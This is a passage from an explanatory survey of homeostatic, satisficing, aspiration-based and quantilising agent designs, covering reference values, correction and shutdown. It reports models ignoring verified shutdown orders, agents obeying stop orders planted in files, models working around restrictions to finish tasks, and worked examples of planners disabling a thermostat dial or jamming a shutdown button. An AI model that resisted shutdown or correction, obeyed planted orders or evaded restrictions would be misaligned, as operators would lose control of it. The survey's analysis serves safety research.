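Pihlakas tested three standard reinforcement learning algorithms, DQN, PPO and A2C, each with three neural network designs. Each version trained from scratch 100 times, for about a million steps each time. GPT-4o mini had only one practice episode and one test episode of 400 steps in each environment, because of the cost. For comparison, Pihlakas included an agent that moved at random and one that followed handwritten rules. The table gives average scores when the grid layout changed between episodes.

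| Environment | Random moves | Best learning algorithm | GPT-4o mini | Handwritten rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, more is better (warm-up) | 0.85 | 19.88 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Food and dangerous squares | −1.15 | 19.81 | 19.85 | 19.89 |
| Food and wandering predators | −3.81 | 19.16 | −67.25 | 18.19 |
| Food level held steady | −90.75 | −90.68 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Food that regrows | 9.04 | 4.67 | 1.05 | 0.64 |
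| Food and drink held steady | −181.76 | −182.10 | −185.50 | 16.12 |
| The same, plus gold | −177.25 | −174.82 | −169.05 | 16.73 |
| The same, plus gold and silver | −176.47 | −173.47 | −167.60 | 16.82 |
| One food square shared by two agents | −87.45 | −81.79 | 11.35 | 41.50 |

DQN learned to collect food almost perfectly, but when it had to keep its food level within a range, it did about as badly as an agent moving at random. The handwritten rules scored 8.20 in the same environment, so the goal was attainable. Keeping the layout fixed raised the best score from a learning algorithm only slightly, to −72.91. The other two algorithms' results are harder to interpret. With changing layouts, A2C scored below 1 even in the warm-up, so its failure to hold a food level steady may have nothing to do with homeostasis.

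The totals also combine the penalties for eating too little and too much. An agent could get a very low score by starving or by overeating, but only overeating would resemble the behaviour of a runaway maximiser. The results therefore show that the agents failed at homeostasis, but not that they were maximising.

Reinforcement learning can produce homeostatic behaviour. The simulated agents that Dulberg and colleagues trained learned to keep four resources near their reference values, although they faced a different environment from the gridworld agents and had drives designed for the purpose. The gridworld results suggest only that standard algorithms don't reliably learn this from a suitable reward without further work. Pihlakas also saw DQN agents do notably well in 95% of trials and fail badly in the other 5%, and a good average score could easily hide those failures.

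GPT-4o mini usually held one variable steady in BioBlue, but it did slightly worse than random movement when it had to hold a food level steady in the grid. In the grid, it also had to find its way to the food, and it no longer saw its rewards during the test. BioBlue has no map, partly to avoid such complications. A single test episode is also too little to support a firm conclusion about the model.

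In the environment with regrowing food, an agent can score well without exercising restraint. The random agent scored best because it took a long time to find any food, which gave the food time to spread across the map. The handwritten rules scored worst because they didn't account for regrowth.

In both projects, the designers specified homeostatic goals correctly, but the agents often failed to meet them. Stating such a goal, in words or as a reward, therefore isn't enough to produce homeostatic behaviour. GPT-4o mini could read its error at every step but, unlike a thermostat, it had no mechanism that made its next output depend on that error. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that training language models on concave rewards would make balance the best strategy. BioBlue doesn't test this, because it changed the models' instructions but not their training.

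## Limiting the search as well as the target

An agent whose goal is to have exactly 100 paperclips may still build a fortress around them, because the goal limits the number of paperclips but not the measures the agent can take to secure them. Some researchers therefore restrict how an agent chooses its plan as well as what the plan should achieve.

### Satisficing as a rule for when to stop

The oldest such restriction is satisficing, which the economist Herbert Simon described in the 1950s. People rarely have the time or knowledge to find the best option, so they set an aspiration level and stop searching when they find an option that meets it.

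Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018), in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*, turn this into a rule for a gambler facing slot machines with unknown odds. Each machine pays either 1 or 0. With an aspiration level *R*, the gambler always plays the machine with the highest value of

*n* × (*E* − *R*)

where *n* is the number of times the gambler has tried the machine and *E* is its average payout so far.

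| Machine | Tries | Average payout | Value when *R* is 0.7 | Value when *R* is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 0.4 | −2.1 | 0.7 |
| B | 2 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.6 |

When *R* is 0.7, neither machine is good enough, and the gambler tries the less familiar one. When *R* is 0.3, both are good enough, and the gambler stays with A because it has a longer record, although B has paid better. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi prove that the gambler eventually settles on a machine whose true odds are higher than *R*, if there is one. If *R* lies between the odds of the best machine and the second best, only the best machine is good enough, so satisficing with that standard amounts to maximising.

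Simon's rule determines when a search ends but not the order in which options are considered. Someone looking for a job mostly comes across ordinary jobs, so the first acceptable one is probably ordinary too. A program that generates plans in some other order may come across an extreme but acceptable plan first, and it will accept that plan under Simon's rule. The lazy satisficer described earlier addresses this by choosing the plan that takes the least effort, but an easy plan can still be drastic.

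### Aspiration-based agents

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes a planner that has no quantity to maximise. The planner keeps several running totals, such as items bought and money spent, and the user specifies which expected final totals are acceptable. In one example, the agent has to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. The agent never combines the totals into a single score, because the user has already decided which trade-offs are acceptable.

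The agent has a model of the probable results of each action. It works backwards from the end of the task to find which totals are achievable from each situation, and checks that some are acceptable. It then chooses an action, adjusts the target to suit the new situation, and repeats.

Suppose an agent in a workshop can make from 2 to 10 paperclips on average, and its target is an average of 6. It has three machines.

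| Machine | Lowest average | Highest average |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 2 | 5 |
| Medium | 4 | 8 |
| Large | 7 | 10 |

The agent may consider any machine first. If it starts with the medium one, 6 is within range, so it uses that machine. If it starts with the large one, the closest it can get is 7, so it needs another machine to bring the average down. The closest the small machine can get is 5, so the agent tosses a fair coin to choose between the two, which gives an average of 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 5 = 6.

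Suppose the agent uses the medium machine and then finds out how good the wire is. Good wire allows 6 to 10 clips and bad wire allows 2 to 6, and the two are equally likely. The target of 6 was halfway between the machine's limits of 4 and 8, so the agent now aims for the middle of the new range, which is 8 clips with good wire and 4 with bad wire. These targets again average 6. Because the agent adjusts its target at every step, the target always stays achievable.

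Dima and colleagues prove that the expected totals will be acceptable if the model is correct and the original target is achievable, but this guarantee covers only the average. The agent could have made exactly 6 clips with either kind of wire, yet it makes 8 or 4. A coin toss between 2 and 10 clips would also meet the target. A homeostatic reward with a squared penalty distinguishes these cases, since the expected penalty is 0 for always making 6, 4 for making 8 or 4, and 16 for making 10 or 2.

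The planner can reduce this spread by preferring actions that keep the adjusted target close to the current one. The user can also specify probabilities instead of amounts, such as at least a 95% chance of making 5 to 7 clips and at most a 1% chance of breaking a machine. The first condition rules out the toss between 2 and 10. It also removes the incentive to build a fortress, because a 95% chance of having the clips is enough. But the fortress is still an acceptable plan, so something else has to steer the agent away from it.

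The planner needs a moderate amount of computation. Preparation takes time proportional to the number of possible transitions between situations. The time for each later step is proportional to the number of available actions. For the simplest kind of target, it also grows at most with the fourth power of the number of totals, so doubling that number could make each step 16 times slower. The planner must also find example policies to map out what is achievable. The time this takes has no proven limit, but in small simulations the number of attempts grew only in proportion to the number of totals.

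The guarantee requires a complete model of a finite world in which no situation recurs, conditions very different from those facing an agent on the internet. Dima and colleagues report promising but preliminary experiments in which an agent with a single total learns what it needs by trial and error. With one total, the planner finds the achievable range by working out how to make as few clips as possible and how to make as many as possible. The planner therefore contains a plan for maximising clips, and would follow it if someone moved the target to the top of the range.

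### Using the freedom that a range leaves

Usually only one or a very few plans will maximise a quantity, while many will bring it within a range. This leaves the planner free to favour safety, because any rule can be used to choose which action it considers first.

Dima and colleagues suggest "disordering potential" as one criterion. It measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it malfunctioned or tried to cause disorder. Suppose one action leaves the agent able to bring about either of 2 futures, and another leaves it able to bring about any of 1,024. Their disordering potentials are 1 bit and 10 bits, so the first action scores better. This criterion loosely penalises power, and it requires no information about what people value. Another criterion measures how far the agent departs from a default policy, perhaps one learned by watching people.

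Dima and colleagues advise against strictly minimising any of these criteria, since that would be optimisation again. Their planner would instead be more likely to choose actions with better safety scores. They also regard choosing randomly among adequate actions as a safety measure in itself, because a random action is unlikely to be special in a harmful way. That is true only if harmful actions are rare among the adequate ones, and on a difficult task they may not be.

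### Quantilisers

In 2015, Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent that chooses at random from actions people might normally take, which she called a quantiliser. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the design. A quantiliser starts with a trusted distribution, which gives each action a probability, such as how likely a person would be to take it. It then ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the best fraction *q* of the distribution and samples from that.

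If the trusted distribution assigns probability *D* to an action, the quantiliser takes that action with probability at most *D*/*q*. Its expected harm is therefore at most 1/*q* times that of the trusted distribution. When *q* is 0.01, the factor is 100. This bound holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful.

Suppose people's plans for a task have scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. One plan in 100,000 gets the top score but does hidden damage worth 50,000 points.

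| *q* | Average score | Chance of the harmful plan | Average score minus expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain imitation) | 50 | 0.001% | 49.5 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 0.01% | 90 |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 0.1% | 49.5 |
| 0.001 | 99.95 | 1% | −400 |

A maximiser would choose the harmful plan every time. The 0.1-quantiliser gets most of the available benefit with little of the risk. Lowering *q* further adds almost nothing to the score but keeps multiplying the risk. A designer who sees only the scores will be tempted to keep lowering it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of agents, compares *q* to a knob that seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly without warning.

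Quantilisers also address the worry that a satisficer might turn itself into a maximiser. MIRI points out that a quantiliser will probably avoid handing its decisions to a maximiser if doing so is very unlikely under the trusted distribution. But if one in 1,000 human plans involves launching a powerful optimiser, a 0.01-quantiliser could do so up to one time in ten. *Embedded Agency* adds that a quantiliser has no special reason to make the agents it builds quantilisers too.

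### When the trusted distribution fails

The limit on harm applies to a single choice. Suppose a disaster requires five harmful steps in a row, and people take each step one time in 100, so they complete the sequence one time in 10 billion. An agent that quantilises separately at every step with a *q* of 0.01 could take every step with certainty. If it instead quantilises once over whole plans, with the same *q*, the chance of disaster is at most one in 100 million. There are usually far too many plans to list, but *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an efficient algorithm for a version of quantilising that covers many steps.

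A quantiliser can also discard good behaviour that nobody has measured. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits an action's true value into the part the designer wrote down and a hidden part. Suppose 1% of workers carry out a slow safety inspection with a hidden value of 990 and the others' work has a hidden value of −10, so the average is zero. The inspections reduce visible output, so a quantiliser that ranks by output drops those workers and gets a hidden value of −10 every time. If the hidden values were 99,000 and −1,000, the average would still be zero, but the quantiliser would get −1,000.

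Carey proves that quantilising gives the best guarantee when hidden effects can be very bad but not very good. When they can be extreme in both directions, only plain imitation has any guarantee. *When to use quantilization* argues that the second case better describes a fully general, autonomous agent, whose actions could have enormous good or bad consequences. Quantilisers would then suit narrower tasks where doing somewhat better than a person is enough.

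Carey tested quantilisers on three games with faulty proxies. In one, a simulated one-legged robot was rewarded for leaning forward instead of for hopping. The quantilisers learned from the human runs that scored best on the proxy, and they outperformed reinforcement learning agents in all three games. With a *q* of 0.01, meaning that they learned from the best 1% of runs, they did much better than plain imitation in the hopping game but somewhat worse in the other two. A shortage of examples may be part of the reason, since the best 1% amounts to about 38 runs in the hopping game but only 9 and 4 in the others.

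The most serious difficulty arises when the trusted distribution is a learned model of people. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) studied agents penalised for departing from such a model, a method they describe as closely related to quantilising. In a situation unlike anything in its training data, a good predictor has to be uncertain about what people would do, so it gives some probability to actions that no person would take. The agent can exploit this. If the model gives a 1% chance to "do whatever scores highest", a 0.01-quantiliser may do that every time.

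Cohen and colleagues prove that, however much human behaviour the model has seen, an agent can wait for a simple event that has never happened before and then follow a nearly reward-maximising policy at a small penalty. Their proof concerns an idealised predictor, but they also trained a language model with reinforcement learning and found that its behaviour, which they describe as bad but not catastrophic, was consistent with the proof. They suggest using a model that asks for help when it is unsure what a person would do, but nobody yet has a practical version to test.

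### Comparing the designs on one task

Suppose an agent has to make 100 paperclips and has four possible plans.

| Plan | Average number of clips | Expected squared error | Share of people who would choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bend the wire by hand | 90 | 150 | 60% |
| Use the workshop's machine | 100 | 4 | 35% |
| Use the machine and recount | 100 | 1 | 4.999% |
| Seize a factory and guard the clips | 100 | 0.001 | 0.001% |

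The homeostatic agent below maximises the negative of the squared error, and the quantiliser ranks plans by the same measure. The aspiration-based agent must average exactly 100 clips, so it can't bend the wire by hand.

| Design | What it limits | Chance of seizing the factory | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeostatic maximiser | The outcome it seeks | 100% | 0.001 |
| Aspiration-based, random choice | The average outcome | 33% | 1.67 |
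| Aspiration-based, weighted by what people do | The average outcome and the choice of plan | 0.0025% | 3.62 |
| 0.1-quantiliser | The departure from normal behaviour | 0.01% | 2.50 |

The homeostatic agent is the most accurate and always seizes the factory. Giving it an acceptable range instead of a score to maximise removes its reason to prefer that plan, but it still picks the plan a third of the time if it chooses at random. The agent becomes much safer when it favours plans that people would choose. However, it then depends on a trusted distribution, as a quantiliser does, and has the same weaknesses.

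Restrictions on choice hurt performance more on tasks that need originality. If only one person in a million would think of an excellent and harmless plan, a 0.1-quantiliser will choose that plan at most one time in 100,000, and it will never choose a plan that no person would consider. An aspiration-based agent that chooses at random avoids this handicap but lacks the protection that the restrictions provide.

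The target still matters when the search is limited. If the quantiliser ranked plans by the number of clips, it would choose from the most productive tenth of human plans, including any that made thousands too many. Ranking by squared error puts those plans near the bottom. A homeostatic goal can therefore prevent overproduction by ordinary means, while the limit on search makes extraordinary methods unlikely.

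### Restricted choice in language models

Best-of-*N* sampling, which is already used with language models and was one of the methods in the 2023 over-optimisation experiments, is close to quantilising. It keeps the highest-scoring of *N* answers, which makes any particular answer at most *N* times as likely as it would be in a single attempt. Picking the best of 100 answers therefore has the same limit as a 0.01-quantiliser, a factor of 100.

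As those experiments showed, choosing from too many answers can make the result worse. Lowering *N*, the number of answers the model writes, would keep the choice closer to the model's normal behaviour. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) leaves *N* unchanged and makes the ranking more cautious by subtracting a penalty from the scores of answers whose reward estimates are uncertain.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) analyses the trade-off between increasing the reward and staying close to the original model. In its experiments, best-of-*N* sampling came close to the best trade-off the theory allows. But when the reward is only a proxy, the results fall further short of the ideal as the proxy's errors grow and as the penalty for departing from the original model weakens. Limiting departure therefore matters most when the proxy is inaccurate.

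*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (Chehade, Ghosal and colleagues, 2025) applies Simon's idea more directly. Its method, SITAlign, requires no retraining and maximises one quality of an answer, such as helpfulness, while keeping others, such as harmlessness, above a threshold. For each token (a word or part of one), it considers ten candidates, estimates how the finished answer would score on each quality, and raises the probability of the candidates that best serve the combined aim.

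They first checked whether a threshold makes sense for harmlessness. GPT-4 classified as harmless over 90% of the answers that scored −12 or more on a scale from −36 to 0, so pushing every answer towards 0 seemed unnecessary. Pushing too hard can also make a model useless. When asked which tools would help to dismember a body, a model trained only for harmlessness replied, "I don't know. NO! NO! Why?"

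With a threshold on harmlessness, SITAlign beat a leading method that maximises a weighted sum of the qualities by 22.3% on helpfulness, measured by how often GPT-4 rated its answers at least as good as the baseline's. With a threshold on humour, the advantage was about 10%. As expected, the weighted-sum method scored higher on the qualities that had thresholds, because SITAlign does not optimise them past their thresholds. Raising the harmlessness threshold reduced helpfulness and, beyond a certain point, improved harmlessness little.

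SITAlign still maximises helpfulness, subject to the thresholds and a penalty for departing from the original model. The thresholds apply to expected scores, so a small chance of a very harmful answer can pass if the other likely answers are harmless enough. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* leaves open whether satisficing reduces over-optimisation of the reward. An experiment could test this by also capping helpfulness and checking the answers with a judge not used to choose them.

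## Choosing reference values and changing them later

The designs described so far all start with a target that somebody has already chosen. A thermostat needs only one, the temperature set on its dial, but an AI assistant that runs an office building needs many. Its designer also has to decide how to measure each variable, how much error to tolerate, how to trade one variable against another, and over what period to judge them.

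### What a building needs

In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026), an agent learns to heat and cool a simulated home with eight zones. It loses reward for the energy it uses and for every degree by which any zone is below 20°C or above 26°C. The energy penalty pushes the agent to the edge of this range, so it should keep the home near 20°C in winter and near 26°C in summer.

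Comfort also depends on humidity and air movement, but the reward leaves them out because the testbed has no sensors for them. *Active Reinforcement Learning for Robust Building Control* (2023) instead uses an index that predicts the percentage of people who would be dissatisfied, and penalises the agent only when the figure is above 20%. It also drops the comfort penalty when the building is empty. This saves energy, but the comfort term then doesn't penalise the agent for letting the pipes freeze overnight.

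The weights depend on the units. By default, the testbed in *SINERGYM* (2024) gives power a weight of *ω* and discomfort a weight of 1 − *ω*, and multiplies each by a scaling constant. To see why the constants matter, suppose a room would be at 10 degrees without heating and each extra degree takes 500 watts. The agent minimises

*ω* × power + (1 − *ω*) × penalty

where the penalty is either the number of degrees below 20 or the square of that number. The table shows the temperature it chooses.

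| Unit of power and weight | Plain penalty | Squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Kilowatts, *ω* = 0.6 | 20 | 19.6 |
| Kilowatts, *ω* = 0.7 | 10 | 19.4 |
| Watts, *ω* = 0.6 | 10 | 10 |

Switching from kilowatts to watts makes the power figure 1,000 times larger, and the agent stops heating altogether. With the plain penalty, a small change in the weight also stops the heating, because the power used for each degree then lowers the agent's score by slightly more than the added warmth raises it. With the squared penalty, the same change makes the room only a fifth of a degree colder.

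*An experimental evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms for HVAC control* (2024) prefers the plain penalty because the weight alone then determines the trade-off, provided the scaling factors are precise, which is hard to achieve. *Building2Building* (2026) divides each term by a constant based on the type of building and the performance of a baseline controller, so that one weight has a similar effect across buildings.

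Grouping also matters because, as Pihlakas warns in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, a large discrepancy can seem small once it is split up. If eight rooms are each 1 degree too cold, their squared errors add up to 8, but squaring the total shortfall gives 64.

The designer must also choose a time scale. If the target is 20 degrees, a room that is at 10 for half the day and 30 for the other half meets it on average. But judging every moment separately can also fail. Pihlakas describes an agent that keeps running between food and drink to balance them at all times, and ends up short of both because it spends most of its time travelling between them.

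### Things nobody listed

One participant in the 2015 discussion of Powers's theory argued that people solve problems while holding countless other things steady. Someone asked to fix a problem assumes everything else should stay as it is. A planner without these background targets treats everything as open to change.

Suppose the owner asks the building assistant to cut electricity use by a tenth and keep every room between 20 and 26 degrees. The assistant could do this by turning off the ventilation. A caretaker would probably never consider that, but if the assistant has no target for air quality, the plan violates none of its targets. Adding a limit on carbon dioxide rules out this plan, but the assistant may then turn off the canteen freezers instead.

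The participant's description of people is plausible, but the protection comes from having the variable on the list. A maximiser that loses points for stale air will leave the ventilation on, while a homeostatic agent with no target for air quality may not. People's lists have gaps too. The same participant suggested that people get hooked on fast food because they never evolved a control loop to prevent it.

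Telling the assistant to hold everything else steady doesn't solve this. If the assistant tries to keep the number of people in the lobby at 12, new visitors count as a disturbance and it has a reason to lock them out. The designer usually wants the assistant to avoid causing changes itself instead. To do that, the assistant has to estimate what would have happened without it, and a reference value doesn't provide that estimate.

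A system trained on extensive data about human behaviour may learn many of the missing targets. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) compares this to a person who finds an unattended albino snake and, despite never having faced this situation, leaves it alone because they know not to steal. Thorstad holds that today's AI models apply their training to new situations in a similar way, though imperfectly. He is criticising a model by Krakovna and Kramár in which training places no constraint on an agent's preferences in situations it has never encountered.

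Thorstad's criticism seems right for a language model, which has read about stale air and spoiled food. But the model also has to give such concerns enough weight when they get in the way of its task. Reading about them may not ensure this, since the Claude models that worked around restrictions to finish their assignments had probably read plenty about respecting restrictions.

### Goods without a natural limit

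Some goals, such as saving lives, have no natural point at which the agent has done enough. If an agent's target is exactly 100 lives saved, it loses points for saving one more. A target of zero people harmed avoids this, but it is easy to specify wrongly. Pihlakas's post gives "number of people not harmed" as an example of a variable whose setpoint should be zero or a negative number. It must mean the number of people harmed, because an agent that took the phrase literally would aim to harm everyone.

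The squared penalty is also a poor fit for harm. Harming the first person adds 1 point to the penalty and harming the hundredth adds 199, so the first victim counts least. Pihlakas considers making some constraints absolute, but notes that this could cause extreme losses elsewhere. For example, an assistant that put fire safety strictly first would turn off every heater in January even if that reduced the risk only slightly.

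For goods without an upper limit, Pihlakas recommends diminishing returns, as with money. For example, if the value of saving *n* lives is the natural logarithm of 1 + *n*, the first life adds 0.69 and the hundredth adds 0.01. Each additional life adds less than the one before, but always adds something.

This curve also makes the agent cautious. It would rather save 100 people for certain, worth 4.62, than take an even chance of saving 250 or nobody, worth 2.76. People in the 2015 discussion saw this caution as an advantage when the gamble is a coin toss that would either double the world's population or wipe it out. An agent that simply counts people is indifferent to that toss, while one with diminishing returns refuses it.

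Diminishing returns are useful for dividing effort between goals, but they don't describe what a life is worth. The hundredth person counts for about a seventieth as much as the first, which few people would accept from an ambulance service. The total also depends on how people are grouped. A hundred lives in one district are worth 4.62, but 50 in each of two districts are worth 7.86.

A city could instead set a target for the service, such as reaching every emergency within eight minutes. This target can be met, and it leaves people to decide how much to spend on saving lives. The difficulty remains, though, because a service that meets the target has no reason to arrive sooner, even for someone who needs help within six minutes.

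### Who sets the reference value

In engineering, reference values usually come from outside the machine, but in Powers's theory they arise inside the organism. An employer, for example, can offer people lunch but can't change how much food their bodies need. The theory also holds that organisms resist anyone who interferes with the things they control.

A machine can have both kinds. The agent in *Active Reinforcement Learning for Robust Building Control* acts by changing the building's heating and cooling setpoints, much as a higher loop in Powers's hierarchy changes the reference values of lower loops. Suppose a higher loop keeps a building's energy use at 100 kilowatt-hours a day by adjusting the thermostats. A tenant turns one up from 20 to 23 degrees, energy use rises, and the loop turns the thermostat down again. It does this without a plan or any information about the tenant, whose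 choice it treats as a disturbance. People therefore have authority over this system only if they can change the energy target.

An external reference value also leaves open who has the authority to set it, so an agent that readily accepts correction needs a way to check who is correcting it. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) hid orders to stop in files that AI agents read during their tasks. The agents should not have obeyed these orders, but Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases. Qwen 3.8 27B never stopped, but it was also among the models most likely to ignore genuine orders.

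### Whether homeostatic agents accept correction

Pihlakas expects homeostatic agents to resist correction less than maximisers do, partly because their setpoints change, which gives them less reason to plan far ahead. Their goals can also include being agreeable and not harming their operators. Pihlakas would still allow an agent to offer a few honest counterarguments.

A simple thermostat doesn't resist correction. If the owner turns the dial from 20 to 15, it starts holding the room near 15. The planner from the earlier examples is different. It minimises 50 × *e*² + *o*² in a room that would be at 10 degrees without heating, and the minimum is 98 when the reference value is 20.

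Suppose the planner predicts that the owner will lower the reference value to 15. If it judges the future by its present reference value, a room held near 15 will incur a penalty of about 1,324 points at every step. Disabling the dial would reduce that penalty by about 1,225 points a step. If the owner were going to choose 19 instead, the reduction would be only 49 points. Because the penalty grows with the square of the error, the planner has 25 times as much reason to prevent a five-degree correction as a one-degree one, so it would resist the largest corrections most.

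The weight on the goal of being agreeable limits which changes the planner will accept. If the planner loses 50 points for each step it blocks the owner, it will accept the change to 19 but not the change to 15.

The designer could make the planner judge each step by the reference value in force at that step. The change to 15 would then cut the planner's penalty from 98 to 24.5, so it would have no reason to prevent the change but would have a reason to talk the owner into it. A setting of 10 would be even better for the planner, because it needs no heating at all. Pihlakas says that an agent should neither resist such changes nor induce them, and that the details still need to be worked out.

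Shutdown raises the same problem. Without heating, the room falls to 10 degrees, and the planner loses 5,000 points a step at its present reference value. In May, when the room stays at 20 by itself, the planner loses nothing by being shut down. Pihlakas's argument that an idle agent has little to lose therefore holds for a finished task, but not for a variable that needs constant attention. A planner that looked only a few moments ahead would have less incentive to resist shutdown, but it couldn't warm the building before people arrive.

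Current AI models usually stop when told to. Biyani and colleagues inserted shutdown orders into recordings of coding tasks and gave seven models a way to check each order's digital signature. In 63,000 tests across three sets of tasks, the models failed to comply 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% of the time. Some kept going even after confirming that the order was genuine, giving unfinished work as the reason. In many other cases they gave no reason, and a stated reason may not be the real cause.

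In all three sets of tasks, the models were most likely to comply when the order to stop said that the task had been cancelled. In recorded sessions with real developers, they failed to comply with 0.3% of these messages and 2.7% of plain orders to stop. This may be because cancelling a task removes the goal, while a plain order to stop leaves it unmet. But the messages differed in other ways too, and these models didn't have homeostatic objectives, so this is only a hint that changing a system's target may work better than interrupting the system while it pursues that target.

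### Making an agent neutral about shutdown

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves theorems suggesting that agents that meet some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause their own shutdown, even when they must give something up to do so. Thorstad replies that preferences can depend on what someone asks for, as when a dog obeys a request to drop something it would rather eat. An agent that wants the room at whatever temperature its owner requests has such a preference.

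Thornley proposes a different remedy, "preferences only between same-length trajectories" (POST). A trajectory is everything that happens to the agent up to its shutdown. A POST agent may prefer one trajectory to another of the same length, but it has no preference between trajectories of different lengths. Given some further assumptions about competent behaviour, it compares its options separately for each possible time of shutdown and ignores how likely each time is.

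Suppose a paperclip machine can allow its operators to shut it down or use one clip's worth of wire to jam the button.

| Choice | Clips if shut down early | Clips if shut down late | Chance of late shutdown | Expected clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 10 | 30 | 10% | 12 |
| Jam the button | 9 | 29 | 90% | 27 |

A maximiser jams the button because 27 is more than 12, whereas a POST agent leaves it alone because that yields one more clip whether shutdown comes early or late. This works even if the agent wants as many clips as possible, so POST doesn't need a notion of "enough". But POST doesn't stop the agent from covering the world in clips until somebody shuts it down.

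POST applies only to the timing of shutdown. If the owner changes a running agent's reference value, the trajectory may be just as long as before, so the agent can still prefer to prevent the change. The owner would have to shut the agent down before retraining it.

The agent also ignores the risk that its behaviour will lead to shutdown. Suppose it can earn its user $1 by honest work or $2 by theft, and will earn another $100 if it is still running the next day. Theft makes shutdown 99% likely and honest work makes it 1% likely, so the expected earnings are $3 from theft and $100 from honest work. The agent steals anyway, because theft pays a dollar more whether or not shutdown follows. Its operators can shut it down and train it to avoid theft, but only after it has stolen.

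Thorstad describes experiments in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents to have this neutrality. The agents collected coins in small grids and could make a game longer by pressing a button. The training reduced their reward for repeatedly choosing games of the same length. The agents learned to choose each length about equally often and to collect nearly as many coins as it allowed.

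Thorstad objects that this measure hides a loss of performance. Suppose a short game offers 1 coin and a long one offers 100. An ordinary agent chooses the long game and gets 100, while a neutral agent averages 50.5 but still gets a perfect score for usefulness. Thorstad considers this a large loss to accept for preventing a problem whose severity nobody has established. The loss should be smaller when a neutral agent can't be sure how long it will run, since it can still invest in the future. But it won't use any resources to stay in operation, even when its owner would want it to.

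### Systems that change their own goals

A system may also replace the reference value its designer chose. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) defines five levels of agency by what a system can change about itself while it runs. The table applies these levels to the building assistant.

| Level | What the system can change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Holds the building at 20 degrees |
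| 2 | Its memory and settings | Learns how quickly each room warms up |
| 3 | Which prepared strategy or goal it uses | Switches between 20 degrees by day and 16 at night |
| 4 | How its parts are connected | Adds a weather forecast and a planner |
| 5 | Its goals | Decides that the building should be at 18 |

At level 3 the system chooses the reference value, but only from a list its designer wrote. At level 5 it can generate a new one. Eslami and Yu still require its designs to stay within a permitted set, so the designer of the building assistant might allow any target from 16 to 24 and let the system set the target within that range.

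A system's target can change during operation without reducing people's authority. In Eslami and Yu's equations, the goal depends on the system's information, which includes its observations, its memory and what people tell it. The owner still controls the target if it changes only at their request, but if the assistant can decide from its own observations that a different target is better, the owner's request is only one influence among several.

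Eslami and Yu also show that a system may become unstable if it changes itself too quickly. In simplified form, their condition for guaranteed stability is

*γ* > *A* + *D* + *L* + *S*

where *γ* is the rate at which errors die away when nothing else changes. The other terms are the losses from learning (*A*), goal changes (*D*), delays (*L*) and switching between strategies or structures (*S*). If *γ* is 1 and the losses are 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, they add up to 0.9 and the system is stable. If the limit on how fast it can revise its goals doubles, *D* rises to 0.6 and the guarantee no longer holds.

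A system that fails the condition may still be stable. In one simulation, Eslami and Yu switched between two controllers that were each stable alone. Their formula required an average of at least 1.30 seconds between switches, but the simulated system became unstable only below about 1.2 seconds.

A system can be stable and still have unacceptable goals. An assistant that decided to keep the offices at 12 degrees could hold them there very steadily. A limit on how quickly it can change its goals would at least give people more time to notice and intervene.
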